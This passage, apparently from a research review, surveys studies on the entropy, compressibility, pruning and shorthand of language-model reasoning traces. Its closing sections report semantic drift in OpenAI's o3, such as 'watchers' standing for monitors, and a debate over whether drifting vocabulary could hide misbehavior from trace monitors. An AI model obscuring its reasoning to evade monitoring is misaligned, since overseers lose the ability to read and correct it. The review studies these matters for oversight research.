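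Papamichalis and Ruane attribute 26% to 41% of the top fifth of positions to connectives and formatting in models with extra mathematical training and in one trained on a stronger model's traces. Connectives can still matter, since "wait" may change how a model's reasoning continues. In one model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about the next content token.

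### Removing the steps the writer was sure of

Li and colleagues used step entropy to decide which parts of a trace to delete. Their theoretical argument is an inequality:

I(S; A | other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

The left side is how much step S tells you about the final answer A if you already have all the other steps. If the model was almost certain to write S, S can't add much. The inequality holds on average over the traces a model might write, and "information" has its technical meaning here. A model that multiplies reliably has almost no uncertainty about how "17 × 23 =" continues, so by this standard "391" adds almost nothing, though it might tell something new to a reader who can't do the multiplication in their head.

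In the experiment, the researchers split each trace at the blank lines, ranked the steps by entropy, and replaced the lowest 80% with a one-token placeholder. They then gave the model the problem and the shortened trace and had it write only the final answer. These are some of the results, including competition problems from AIME, a US math contest:

| Model | Problems | Fewer tokens | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, pruned trace |
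|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH-500 | 29.7% | 88.17% | 88.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 36.3% | 63.33% | 56.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | AIME 2024 | 43.5% | 65.52% | 58.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | AIME 2025 | 39.8% | 58.62% | 51.72% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 44.9% | 79.31% | 81.48% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a change of 7 points is about two problems. The larger tests are more informative. Accuracy fell from 63.74% to 62.17% on a collection of 40,000 problems, and from 48.39% to 47.31% on another of 90,000. These drops are small given that four-fifths of the steps were removed.

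It is less clear whether choosing steps by their entropy helped. Li and colleagues chose the 80% figure in a pilot with 50 problems, where removing random steps started to hurt accuracy at 40%. Both percentages count steps rather than text. The low-entropy steps were short, so 80% of them made up only about 40% of the tokens. A random 40% of the steps should also contain about 40% of the tokens, so both methods may have started to fail after removing roughly the same amount of text.

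How much the trace helps the model also matters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.09% with its full trace and 93.86% with no trace, so almost any pruning method would look good there. On AIME 2024, the same model scored 79.13% with the full trace, 74.07% with the pruned trace and 62.07% with none.

### Does entropy beat picking at random?

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the comparison at equal token counts. The researchers tested six models on six sets of math, logic and science problems. They kept between 1% and 90% of each trace, selecting high-entropy, low-entropy or random sentences, and measured how much of the full trace's accuracy was retained. Keeping high-entropy sentences corresponds to Li and colleagues' method, which deletes low-entropy ones.

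Neither rule reliably beat random selection. On AIME 2025, keeping the high-entropy sentences was worse than random selection for all six models. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, random selection preserved 87% of the full trace's accuracy, averaged across lengths, compared with 81% for high-entropy sentences and 74% for low-entropy ones. There were a few exceptions, such as Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, where high-entropy sentences did 3 points better than random selection. The study tested no DeepSeek models and divided traces into sentences instead of blocks, so it isn't an exact replication, but it gives good reason to doubt that entropy is a general guide to which sentences matter.

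Individual tokens behave differently. Li and colleagues found that deleting low-entropy tokens quickly ruined accuracy, which they attributed to broken grammar. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* also found that keeping low-entropy tokens often beat random selection in math, but traced the advantage to digits. Digits tend to have low entropy because the model has few options when the context calls for a number, and they are also the content of a math problem. When the researchers excluded tokens with digits from the low-entropy selection, the advantage disappeared.

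The model did badly when given only the digits from a trace, but it did better when the researchers also restored the activations it had computed at those positions while reading the full trace. With those activations, keeping digits recovered 90% of the full accuracy on AIME 2025 using 9% of the trace's tokens, averaged over the six models. Keeping random tokens took 32%. The activations at one position can carry information from all the text before it, which a person reading only the digits doesn't have.

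Papamichalis and Ruane found a further problem with experiments that feed a shortened trace back to a model. Traces often state the answer before they end, so the model can just copy it. In their tests, copying accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy. After they removed the restated answers, none of the methods for scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken block of the trace.

### Dispensable to whom?

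People also write more than a solution needs. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) built an automatic measure that flagged about half of the human-written steps in GSM8K as wordy or repetitive. Of the 11,899 flagged steps, only 184 (1.5%) were candidates for removal, mostly because they repeated the previous step. The rest were marked for merging into denser wording.

One of its components uses GPT-2, a small, older language model, as the reader:

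density = log(perplexity) / length

The logarithm of perplexity is already the average surprisal per token, so this formula divides by length twice. With an average surprisal of 3 nats, a 10-token step scores 0.3 and a 40-token step scores 0.075, which is below the cutoff of 0.1. The measure can flag a step for being long even if its tokens are as surprising as those of a shorter step.

Lee and Yu then tried shortening traces written by a Llama model. Rewriting and merging steps, with a few deletions, cut the tokens on GSM8K by 31% and lowered accuracy from 82.03% to 81.12%. They describe steps that seem to make little progress as "connective tissue". Deleting these steps instead of merging them lowered accuracy to 76.65%.

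One human solution reads "Child = 44/11 = $4", and the next line says that each child's ticket is $4. Lee and Yu's measure flags the second line because it repeats a value, but the line also explains that "Child" stands for the price of a child's ticket. A model given the problem may not need that explanation, but someone reading an excerpt might find it the most helpful line in the solution.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found direct evidence that people misjudge which steps a model relies on. They removed single sentences from traces on GSM8K problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change the later one if removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let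 me break this down step by step", which most readers would probably skip. The test measured changes to the next bit of text, not the final answer, so a sentence could count as influential just for changing the order in which the model said things.

The pruning experiments show that a model can often reach its answer without much of the text in its trace. They tested the model's answers, not whether people could follow the shortened traces. A step that isn't needed for the answer can still help a reader check the arithmetic, learn what a symbol stands for, or see why the model revised an earlier conclusion.

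### Fewer tokens, same words

Zhao and colleagues shorten traces in a way that avoids this problem. They distinguish "structural" tokens, which belong to recurring phrases such as "let us verify", from "organic" tokens, which carry problem-specific content. Once a model has started a stock phrase, the rest is usually easy to predict. Across 10,000 traces, the later tokens of common phrases had an average entropy of 1.03 bits, compared with 1.27 bits for tokens outside those phrases. The gap is modest overall, but for phrases of 16 or more tokens the reduction was 79%.

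Their method gives each common phrase its own token, which they call a supertoken. They start with a model's own traces and repeatedly join the most frequent pairs of neighboring tokens, even across spaces, so that "Let's check" goes from three tokens to one. After filtering out fragments like "is the", they add the 250 most common phrases to the model's vocabulary and train the model to use them.

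Training with supertokens shortened traces by an average of 8.1% in tokens across three models and five math benchmarks. Training on the same data without supertokens changed the length by only 0.5%. Of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, three kept accuracy within 2 points of the original, 11 gave inconclusive accuracy results, and one showed a real loss, from 78.1% to 74.8%.

Software can expand every supertoken into the words it stands for, so a person reading the trace sees ordinary text. Despite the paper's title, supertokens are not shorthand in the sense of using fewer words. Re-encoding an existing trace with supertokens lowers the token count but leaves the bytes of the expanded text unchanged, so gzip gives the same compression ratio for that text.

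Merging tokens into a single supertoken does change measures per token. Suppose the three tokens of "Let's check" have surprisals of 2, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, an average of 0.8 bits per token. If the model gives the whole phrase the same probability as before, the supertoken has a surprisal of 2.4 bits. The information per token has tripled, although the reader sees the same two words.

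## What have compression ratios found in reasoning traces?

Researchers mostly run file compressors over reasoning traces to find out whether a model that writes 15,000 tokens is doing a lot of reasoning or repeating itself. Low compression ratios are a good sign of repetition. High ratios are much harder to interpret, and none of the studies below checked whether people find high-ratio traces difficult to read.

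### Twelve models on one kind of puzzle

The most detailed results come from Kaiser and colleagues, who ran zlib on 142,800 traces from the CogniLoad benchmark. Each CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, lists statements that change their clothes, location and so on, and ends with a question about one person. For example, everyone wearing green socks might have to put on a pink hat. Twelve of the 25 models tested had visible traces. The compression analysis leaves out OpenAI's and Google's models because their traces are hidden.

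Kaiser and colleagues use the term compressed-signal tokens for a trace's token count multiplied by its ratio. A model's density factor is its total compressed-signal tokens divided by its total tokens. Suppose a model writes one trace of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.30 and another of 9,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.10. Then

density factor = (1,000 × 0.30 + 9,000 × 0.10) / 10,000 = 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.12

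The plain average of the two ratios is 0.20. The density factor is lower because the long, repetitive trace counts nine times as much as the short one.

Across the 12 models, the density factor ranged from 0.052 to 0.255. These are five of them, with the compressed-signal tokens worked out from the first two columns:

| Model | Average tokens | Density factor | Compressed-signal tokens | Accuracy |
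|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4,592 | 0.182 | 840 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14,690 | 0.052 | 760 | 19% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 11,060 | 0.214 | 2,370 | 35% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 12,013 | 0.144 | 1,730 | 51% |
| GLM-4.5-air | 9,935 | 0.255 | 2,530 | 59% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, wrote more than three times as much as its 70-billion-parameter relative, but slightly less after discounting repetition. Its plain average compression ratio was 0.175, far above its density factor of 0.052, so the worst repetition must be in its longest traces. One excerpt starts sensibly, then drifts into a list of clothes that keeps returning to "wearing a green hat".

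EXAONE-Deep-32B wastes tokens in a way that zlib mostly doesn't detect. Kaiser and colleagues count a puzzle's workload as the number of conditions to check plus the number of relevant changes to apply. EXAONE used 15.35 compressed-signal tokens per unit of work, the most of the 12 models, compared with 4.03 for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They call this dense but costly verbosity. In the excerpt they give, EXAONE quotes one statement after another, labels each irrelevant, and then raises the possibility of checking again. The process is repetitive, but the quoted statements differ enough that the text doesn't compress unusually well.

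Phi-4-reasoning has a low density factor and uses 8.27 compressed-signal tokens per unit of work, so its traces are both repetitive and long. An excerpt from a related model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, shows what this can look like. To work out the color of one character's underwear, the model goes through rules 9 to 56 and notes that each one changed nothing. This is tedious but easy to follow, and the puzzle requires keeping track of changes.

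The puzzles themselves also reuse a small set of phrases, so a model that quotes them will get a lower ratio. Kaiser and colleagues looked at the final stretch of traces that hit the token limit. On CogniLoad, an average of 78% of that text overlapped with the puzzle, compared with 18% on GSM8K. This may partly explain why models' density rankings on CogniLoad barely carried over to other benchmarks. Rankings by compressed-signal tokens per unit of work carried over much better, with correlations of 0.88, 0.64 and 0.82, presumably because that measure depends heavily on how much a model writes.

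Accuracy isn't closely related to density either. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had the third-highest density factor, 0.231, but answered only 26% of the puzzles correctly. Kaiser and colleagues call the ratio a surface diagnostic, since a trace that barely compresses can still be wrong and one that compresses well can contain useful reasoning.

### Similar length, different amounts of repetition

Wu and colleagues used gzip to compare ways of training a model to write less. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the most repetitive model in the CogniLoad study. The model's average compression ratio on GSM8K was 0.356, about twice its plain average on CogniLoad. This gap is probably due mainly to the task, since the model needed only 1,869 tokens per GSM8K problem, though the two studies also differ slightly in what they compressed.

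Constraint-Rectified Training (CRT) compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. As long as the model is about as accurate as the copy, CRT trains it to write less. If accuracy falls too far, CRT stops rewarding brevity and trains for correct answers until accuracy recovers. A second stage then improves accuracy while holding the length roughly constant.

The table compares the original model with versions trained by CRT and three other methods. The last three columns show average gzip ratios on GSM8K.

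| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,869 | 84.43% | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.323 |
| O1-Pruner-4.0 | 1,561 | 84.39% | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.335 |
| ThinkPrune-1k | 1,128 | 81.54% | 0.388 | 0.395 | 0.363 |
| ACPO | 1,252 | 82.78% | 0.397 | 0.405 | 0.366 |
| CRT | 1,172 | 84.64% | 0.423 | 0.433 | 0.383 |

The most informative comparison is between ThinkPrune-1k and CRT. CRT's responses are 44 tokens longer on average, which should lower their compression ratio slightly, but it is 0.035 higher. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that average length misses differences in redundancy. The evidence would be stronger if they had compressed windows of equal size, because methods with the same average length can have different mixes of short and long responses.

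Wrong answers had lower ratios than correct ones in all five versions, by 0.03 to 0.05. This difference may not be a reliable way to spot mistakes, because wrong answers also tend to be longer, which lowers the ratio by itself. Hard problems could easily cause both the extra length and the errors. Wu and colleagues leave open whether repetition is directly linked to correctness.

The model's responses to one problem show what CRT removed. The problem is to find how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. After 10 training steps, the model wrote 579 tokens. It found the answer early, then kept returning to what "half that much" might mean. After 50 steps it wrote 268 tokens, and after 110 steps it wrote 134, with the reasoning reduced to three plain sentences. All three responses reach the right answer, and the last is the easiest to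 read, with no abbreviations or unusual words. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can become much less repetitive without inventing shorthand.

### Catching loops

Compression is most clearly useful for detecting loops, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that looping had become less severe as chatbots improved, but returned with reasoning models. It suggests that examples of backtracking and reflection in the training data make models more prone to looping.

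The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Zyphra used compression to detect repetition during reinforcement learning. The training software divides each response into chunks with a fixed number of tokens and compresses them in order with zlib, which can refer back to the previous 1,024 bytes. If any chunk's compression ratio is below 0.05, the response earns no reward for the task, even if the final answer is correct. Otherwise, a model that repeated itself for pages before giving the right answer would learn to do so again.

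Measuring each chunk separately makes loops much easier to detect. Suppose a response has 20 chunks of equal size. Nineteen have a ratio of 0.40, and one is a loop with a ratio of 0.02. The average is 0.381, which looks normal, but the 0.02 is obvious when that chunk is measured on its own. The short window can still miss very long loops. Zyphra's threshold also doesn't carry over to the other studies, because Zyphra compresses token ID numbers rather than text.

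The same string matching can stop a loop while the model is still writing. *LZ Penalty* (2025) uses it to discourage a model from continuing a repeated passage, with a penalty that depends on how long the match is and how recently the earlier copy appeared. The paper reports that this eliminated degenerate loops without reducing accuracy on reasoning benchmarks.

Other researchers count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) defines the repeat rate as

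repeat rate = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

If each item between spaces counts as a token, "so 3x = 15 so 3x = 15" contains five overlapping runs of four tokens. The last run is the same as the first, so only four are distinct and the repeat rate is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The paper tracked this rate in the traces of a small Qwen model and found less repetition with its own training method than with a standard form of reinforcement learning.

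Repeat rates also depend on length. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models that wrote longer traces had higher 4-gram repetition. The paper acknowledges that some of this is unavoidable, because a long text has more chances to reuse a phrase. But the researchers read many of the traces and confirmed that they were stuck in loops. One model had a repetition score above 0.6 on one benchmark.

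A stricter test avoids most false alarms. *SEER* (2025) looked for repeated 30-grams in 3,298 traces that hit the token limit, and classified 2,848 (86.4%) as loops. The researchers think this is an underestimate, since their detector may miss shorter or weaker repetition. The share probably varies a lot between tasks. In the cut-off traces that Kaiser and colleagues examined, about 50% of the 4-grams in the final stretch were repeats on CogniLoad, compared with 7% on GSM8K.

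Developers can also use these tests to clean up training data. *JT-DA* (2025) describes a table-analysis model whose developers discarded traces with too many repeated 10-grams. A separate filter removed traces in which more than half the tokens were generic filler. This filter catches padding that a repetition test could miss, because a model can ramble without repeating a phrase.

All of these methods depend on repeated wording, so they may detect a loop late. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that traces start repeating ideas before they repeat exact wording. To predict loops earlier, it used the model's internal activations instead of the text.

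### High ratios are harder to interpret

In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several frontier models and found that GPT-6 Astra's traces had the highest zlib ratio, which they treat as a coarse measure of redundancy. A trace with a high ratio barely compresses, so it is not stuck in a simple loop, but the ratio might be high for many reasons.

Ordinary editing can make a text denser. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus solve competition math problems and then rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible, keeping enough information to infer the answer. They measured the results with a language model, Mistral-7B, instead of a file compressor. The rewrites were about a quarter as long and needed more bits per character, because Opus had removed predictable phrases that readers can usually do without,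 such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore,".

In a separate test, Rinberg and colleagues generated several solutions to each problem and picked the one that compressed best. The accuracy of these picks was within a few percentage points of random selection, which is another reason to doubt that compressibility is strongly related to correct reasoning.

The choice of compressor can reverse a comparison. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an average gzip ratio of 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, so the machine text was harder to compress. But the machine text was easier to predict with the language model GPT-2, with a perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0 for the human text. Both results can hold because gzip has no built-in model of English, so varied but conventional prose can compress poorly with gzip and still be predictable with GPT-2.

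These figures show the opposite pattern from the earlier finding that model-written news summaries were more repetitive than human ones. Because the figures are for general prose, they don't provide a baseline for mathematical reasoning. Neither Kaiser and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compressed human solutions to the problems they used, so it is unclear whether CRT's ratio of 0.423 is high, low or typical for a person writing out the same math.

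Zyphra's training setup handles strange text separately from repetition. According to the report, developers could arguably filter out both extremes of compressibility, but Zyphra's automatic penalty applies only to very low ratios. To detect gibberish, Zyphra tracks the share of tokens with high ID numbers in the vocabulary, a rough proxy for rare tokens. A rise in that share often came before other signs of failure. Both checks would probably miss a trace written like "E1 s5 T15", because it consists of common letters and digits and needn't repeat itself.

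## Does pressure to be brief produce shorthand, and does the shorthand save tokens?

A length penalty rewards a model for writing less, but it doesn't determine what the model leaves out. In a controlled experiment, a small model responded to the penalty by dropping optional words, which readers hardly miss. The stranger traces from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models are harder to attribute to a length penalty, because many of their abbreviations and odd words save no tokens.

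### A length penalty changes a model's grammar

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. For an event in which "he" mails "a book" to "the kids", the model can write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The training examples also included the optional "that" in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". As a control, they added a pair of equal length, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up".

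The reward for a sentence y was

R(y) = c(y) × f(y) − λ|y|

where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if it doesn't, f is 1 if the format is right, |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In half of the 24 runs they also used KL regularization, a deduction that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those it started with. They gave this deduction a weight, β, of 0.04.

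The length penalty favors the shorter sentence, while KL regularization favors the model's original habits. If both versions are correct and they differ by Δ tokens, the best compromise is

p(short) / p(long) = [p₀(short) / p₀(long)] × e^(λΔ/β)

where p₀ stands for the original model's probabilities. Suppose the original model used each version half the time. For a saving of one token, the share of short versions would rise to 56% with a penalty of 0.01, 68% with 0.03 and 92% with 0.1. With no KL regularization, β is zero and there is no compromise to reach, so only the length of training limits the shift.

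With KL regularization, the model's preference for shorter versions grew gradually as the penalty increased. Without it, even the smallest penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions. People, by contrast, use both versions and are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

In runs with no length penalty and no KL regularization, the model ended up using the shorter version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Rewarding correct answers was therefore enough to change the model's style, but the direction of the change was arbitrary. With a length penalty, the style changed in the same direction in every run.

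These penalties were large. Under the formula, a penalty of 0.0001 per token with the same KL regularization would raise the odds of a version one token shorter by only 0.25%. Weaker regularization would increase the effect, so a length penalty's influence on wording depends on both the size of the penalty and the strength of the regularization.

### The habit spreads, but not very far

Clark and colleagues then tested whether the model also preferred the shorter version of constructions that it had never seen in training:

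| Shorter version | Longer version | Tokens saved | Did the length penalty increase the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | 1 | Yes |
| noticed the old house's roof | noticed the roof of the old house | 1 | Only without KL regularization |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | 1 | No, the original model already preferred it |
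| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | 2 | No |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | usually 2 | No |

The model seems to have learned to omit "that", along with a weaker habit that sometimes extended to possessives. It also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", so what it learned went beyond the exact sentences it practiced on. But it didn't learn to prefer whatever is shortest, since the penalty had no effect on the last two pairs, which offer the largest savings.

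The experiment also couldn't have produced a private code, because a sentence counted as correct only if it contained every phrase from the event word for word. A model that shortened "the professor" to "prof" would have lost the reward. All the shorter versions in the table are ordinary English. The result shows that a length penalty can push a model toward clipped grammar when it is available, but not what a model would do in thousands of tokens of unsupervised reasoning, where only the final answer has to be right.

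### Do current models write this way?

The same paper looks for similar habits in the public output of 14 models. Nine are at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. The sample contains 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, though not every model did every task.

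They counted features that could come from pressure to pack more into fewer words. These include object relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), long strings of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, and pairs of neighboring words that never occur in a reference collection.

In the essays, all nine of the larger models used inanimate subjects and rare word combinations more often than people did. The human essays were high-scoring ones by American students in grades 6 to 12, and a capable adult might also use more unusual word combinations than a school student. In conversation, most of the nine also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than appeared in film and television subtitles.

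To compare texts with the same content, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had probably used it in place of a more ordinary alternative. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the larger models. Relative clauses without "that" also mostly became less common, while those with "that" became more common, which fits the idea that the models prefer to skip optional words.

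Translation makes almost any text more conventional, so some of this change would happen with human writing too. But rare word pairs changed little or not at all for the Llama models and the Olmo base model, which suggests that translation doesn't explain the whole effect. Among the Olmo models, the effect was larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and largest in the version trained to reason.

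You would expect that ordering if training for correct answers encourages dense writing, but the Olmo versions differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the companies knows how much length pressure the larger models were under. The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap in eight of them. Clark and colleagues consider this a measurable improvement, although they don't know what Anthropic changed.

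The researchers analyzed only the last message in each turn, which the model writes for a user, and no reasoning traces. Developers have good reason to keep those messages readable, so traces could be considerably denser. Traces could also be wordier, since a model working through a problem often repeats itself.

### Which words does a penalty make cheap to drop?

An ordinary length penalty is the same for every token, so the model gains most by dropping the tokens that do least to help it reach the right answer. Predictable words are obvious candidates. In "Subtract 5 from both sides", the word "sides" adds little because it is easy to predict from "both", yet dropping it reduces the penalty as much as dropping the "5" would.

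Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, call this a "flat tax" and propose an alternative. Their penalty is the trace's total surprisal under a separate language model that never sees the problem:

R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × Σ −log q(zₜ | earlier tokens in the trace)

Here zₜ is the token at position t, q is the separate model's probability for it, and β now sets the strength of this penalty. The ordinary length penalty is the special case where q is the same for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000, each token then adds log 150,000, or about 11.9 nats, so the total depends only on the number of tokens.

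With a real language model supplying q, predictable tokens become nearly free. This can reverse the incentive to invent abbreviations. Take the algebra step from earlier, and suppose that the full sentence has 24 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.8 nats, while "E1 s5 T15" has 6 tokens with an average of 5 nats:

| Version of the step | Cost in tokens | Cost in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 24 | 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 nats |
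| E1 s5 T15 | 6 | 6 × 5 = 30 nats |

Unlike a length penalty, a surprisal penalty favors full sentences over abbreviations. This protection may weaken over a long trace, because the separate model predicts each token from the text before it. After a few pages of the same shorthand, its tokens would probably become more predictable. A surprisal penalty should therefore discourage a model from starting a private shorthand more than from continuing one.

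Massoli and colleagues trained two small reasoning models with each kind of penalty and compared versions that wrote about the same amount. On average across five benchmarks of math and science problems, the surprisal penalty did better:

| Model | Penalty | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Length | 5,224 | 46.0% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Surprisal | 5,113 | 49.9% |
| DLER-1.5B | Length | 2,813 | 47.0% |
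| DLER-1.5B | Surprisal | 2,789 | 48.6% |

The surprisal penalty also reduced filler, even though it barely penalizes predictable words. The researchers counted expressions such as "Wait", "Let me double-check" and "Alternatively" in 1,432 pairs of traces. For DeepScaleR, there were 12.2 per 1,000 tokens with the length penalty and 7.5 with the surprisal penalty. For DLER, the rate fell from 10.6 to 5.3. These counts used the most accurate length-penalized versions rather than the ones in the table, so the traces differed in length, but the rates per 1,000 tokens adjust for that.

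The likely reason is that small penalties add up. A 300-token detour at 0.1 nats per token adds 30 nats to the penalty, as much as the abbreviation in the example, and contributes nothing if the model already had the answer. Cutting the detour lowers the penalty more than cutting one predictable word from a useful sentence. The model does this in the sample traces that Massoli and colleagues print. One problem is to find the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model wrote 965 tokens, trying 98 before 97 and then checking its answer. After training with the surprisal penalty, it wrote 210 tokens in complete sentences.

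The researchers didn't count missing articles or verbs, so we don't know whether training with a length penalty made the traces clipped. A surprisal penalty also depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Massoli and colleagues warn that a weak model's predictions become nearly uniform, which turns the method back into a length penalty. A model from another family may split text into tokens differently and penalize harmless formatting.

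### DeepSeek's abbreviations save almost nothing

DeepSeek V3.2 looks like a good example of shorthand caused by a length penalty. DeepSeek trained it with one, along with a reward for keeping to a single language, and its traces get more clipped as they go on. The LessWrong essay that documented this raises the question of whether the abbreviations save tokens. If the model were inventing a more efficient language, its new words should use fewer tokens than the old ones.

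The abbreviations mostly don't save tokens. "Fish" takes one token and its abbreviation "Fs" takes two, and "Dg" also takes more than "Dog". "Ct" and "Bd" take one token each, the same as "Cat" and "Bird". Writing out the shortened words in a later passage, where the abbreviations were already in use, reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The model had also spent tokens listing the abbreviations beforehand.

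The author concludes that the model is imitating people's rough notes. People shorten "Dog" to "Dg" to save a keystroke, and a model trained on their notes could pick up the habit without getting the benefit. The Chinese that occasionally appears in traces also points to imitation. One trace contains the nonsensical 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 (roughly "don't know either"). The last characters sound the same, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. Models don't type, so the mistake probably came from human text.

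This is good evidence that these particular abbreviations don't form an efficient new language, but it is weaker evidence about length penalties in general. The comparison of 92 and 89 tokens covers only one passage. It also restored only the shortened words, not the verbs and other words that had been left out, and leaving those out does save tokens. If note-like text is shorter overall, a length penalty could reinforce the whole style, including abbreviations that use slightly more tokens. At 0.0001 per token, the three extra tokens would lower the model's reward by 0.0003, which is probably too little for training to remove them.

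The model could therefore have learned the shorthand style from human text and used it more often because of the length penalty. Measuring the penalty's contribution would require comparing V3.2 with a version trained without the penalty, and DeepSeek hasn't published such a comparison.

Shorthand that comes from human writing can still be hard to read, since personal notes can baffle everyone except the person who wrote them. One commenter on the essay said that traces from a different model, OpenAI's o3 before safety training, reminded them of their own shorthand notes on a phone. The author answers this kind of worry by arguing that English has a lot of room to become denser, since good essayists already pack in far more than a typical trace does and readers can still follow them.

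### The odd words in OpenAI's traces

OpenAI's models are the main evidence for a different process, semantic drift, in which words change meaning without necessarily getting shorter. In March 2026, OpenAI described this happening while it trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. The model began to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it. These words were rare early in this stage of training but became more common later, when a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the scenario the model had been given.

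Similarly, the model used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, loosely for things connected with deception, testing or alignment. Across five tests of whether models deceive or break rules, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay, the rate reached 0.35 per 1,000 tokens.

Other words are easier to spot because they rarely occur elsewhere. In an earlier study of scheming, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research compared how often words appear in traces and in ordinary web text. The same commenter reports that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more frequent in the traces. How common that makes the word in the traces depends on how rare it is on the web. If web text contained it once in 100 million words, a 60,000-fold increase would mean once in about 1,700 words.

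The essay's author had suspected that people were seeing only the strangest one in a thousand examples. The study found the odd vocabulary in reasoning traces for ordinary science questions too, at even higher rates than in the scheming tests. The author then accepted that the words were very common, but still thinks the passages people quote are unusually strange.

These words probably don't save tokens. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders", and a string like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" uses tokens without adding any obvious meaning. It is less clear whether foreign words save tokens. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, against 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but whether they were shorter isn't reported.

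Comparing word frequencies works well for detecting "overshadow" but poorly for "watchers", because the change in "watchers" was mainly in what it referred to. OpenAI's researchers found words of this kind only through extensive reading.

### Is drift what normally happens?

Researchers disagree about what o3 implies for other models. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, a co-author of OpenAI's post argues that outcome-based training causes semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. In this account, familiar words gradually take on meanings that a monitor doesn't know, which would be enough to hide misbehavior without the model inventing a new language. Clear traces from other companies' models would then be weak evidence against drift, since those companies may have trained the traces to be clear.

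A skeptical commenter replies that o3 is an outlier. The traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models read much more like ordinary English, even though some of those models are more capable than o3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits the drift theory especially poorly, because its training recipe was so simple, yet the skeptic finds it easier to read than o3. The OpenAI researcher responds that R1-Zero's traces were bad enough that DeepSeek took countermeasures when training R1.

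The skeptic also objects that if unclear traces count as evidence for drift, while clear traces only suggest that the developer intervened, then no trace could count against the theory. That is fair, but the skeptic's alternative has the same problem. The skeptic suspects that legibility depends on details such as how the model wrote before reinforcement learning began, and outsiders can't check those details either. Sullivan and Koller's proof that outcome rewards put no limit on drift doesn't help here, because it doesn't show how far training moves a model in practice.

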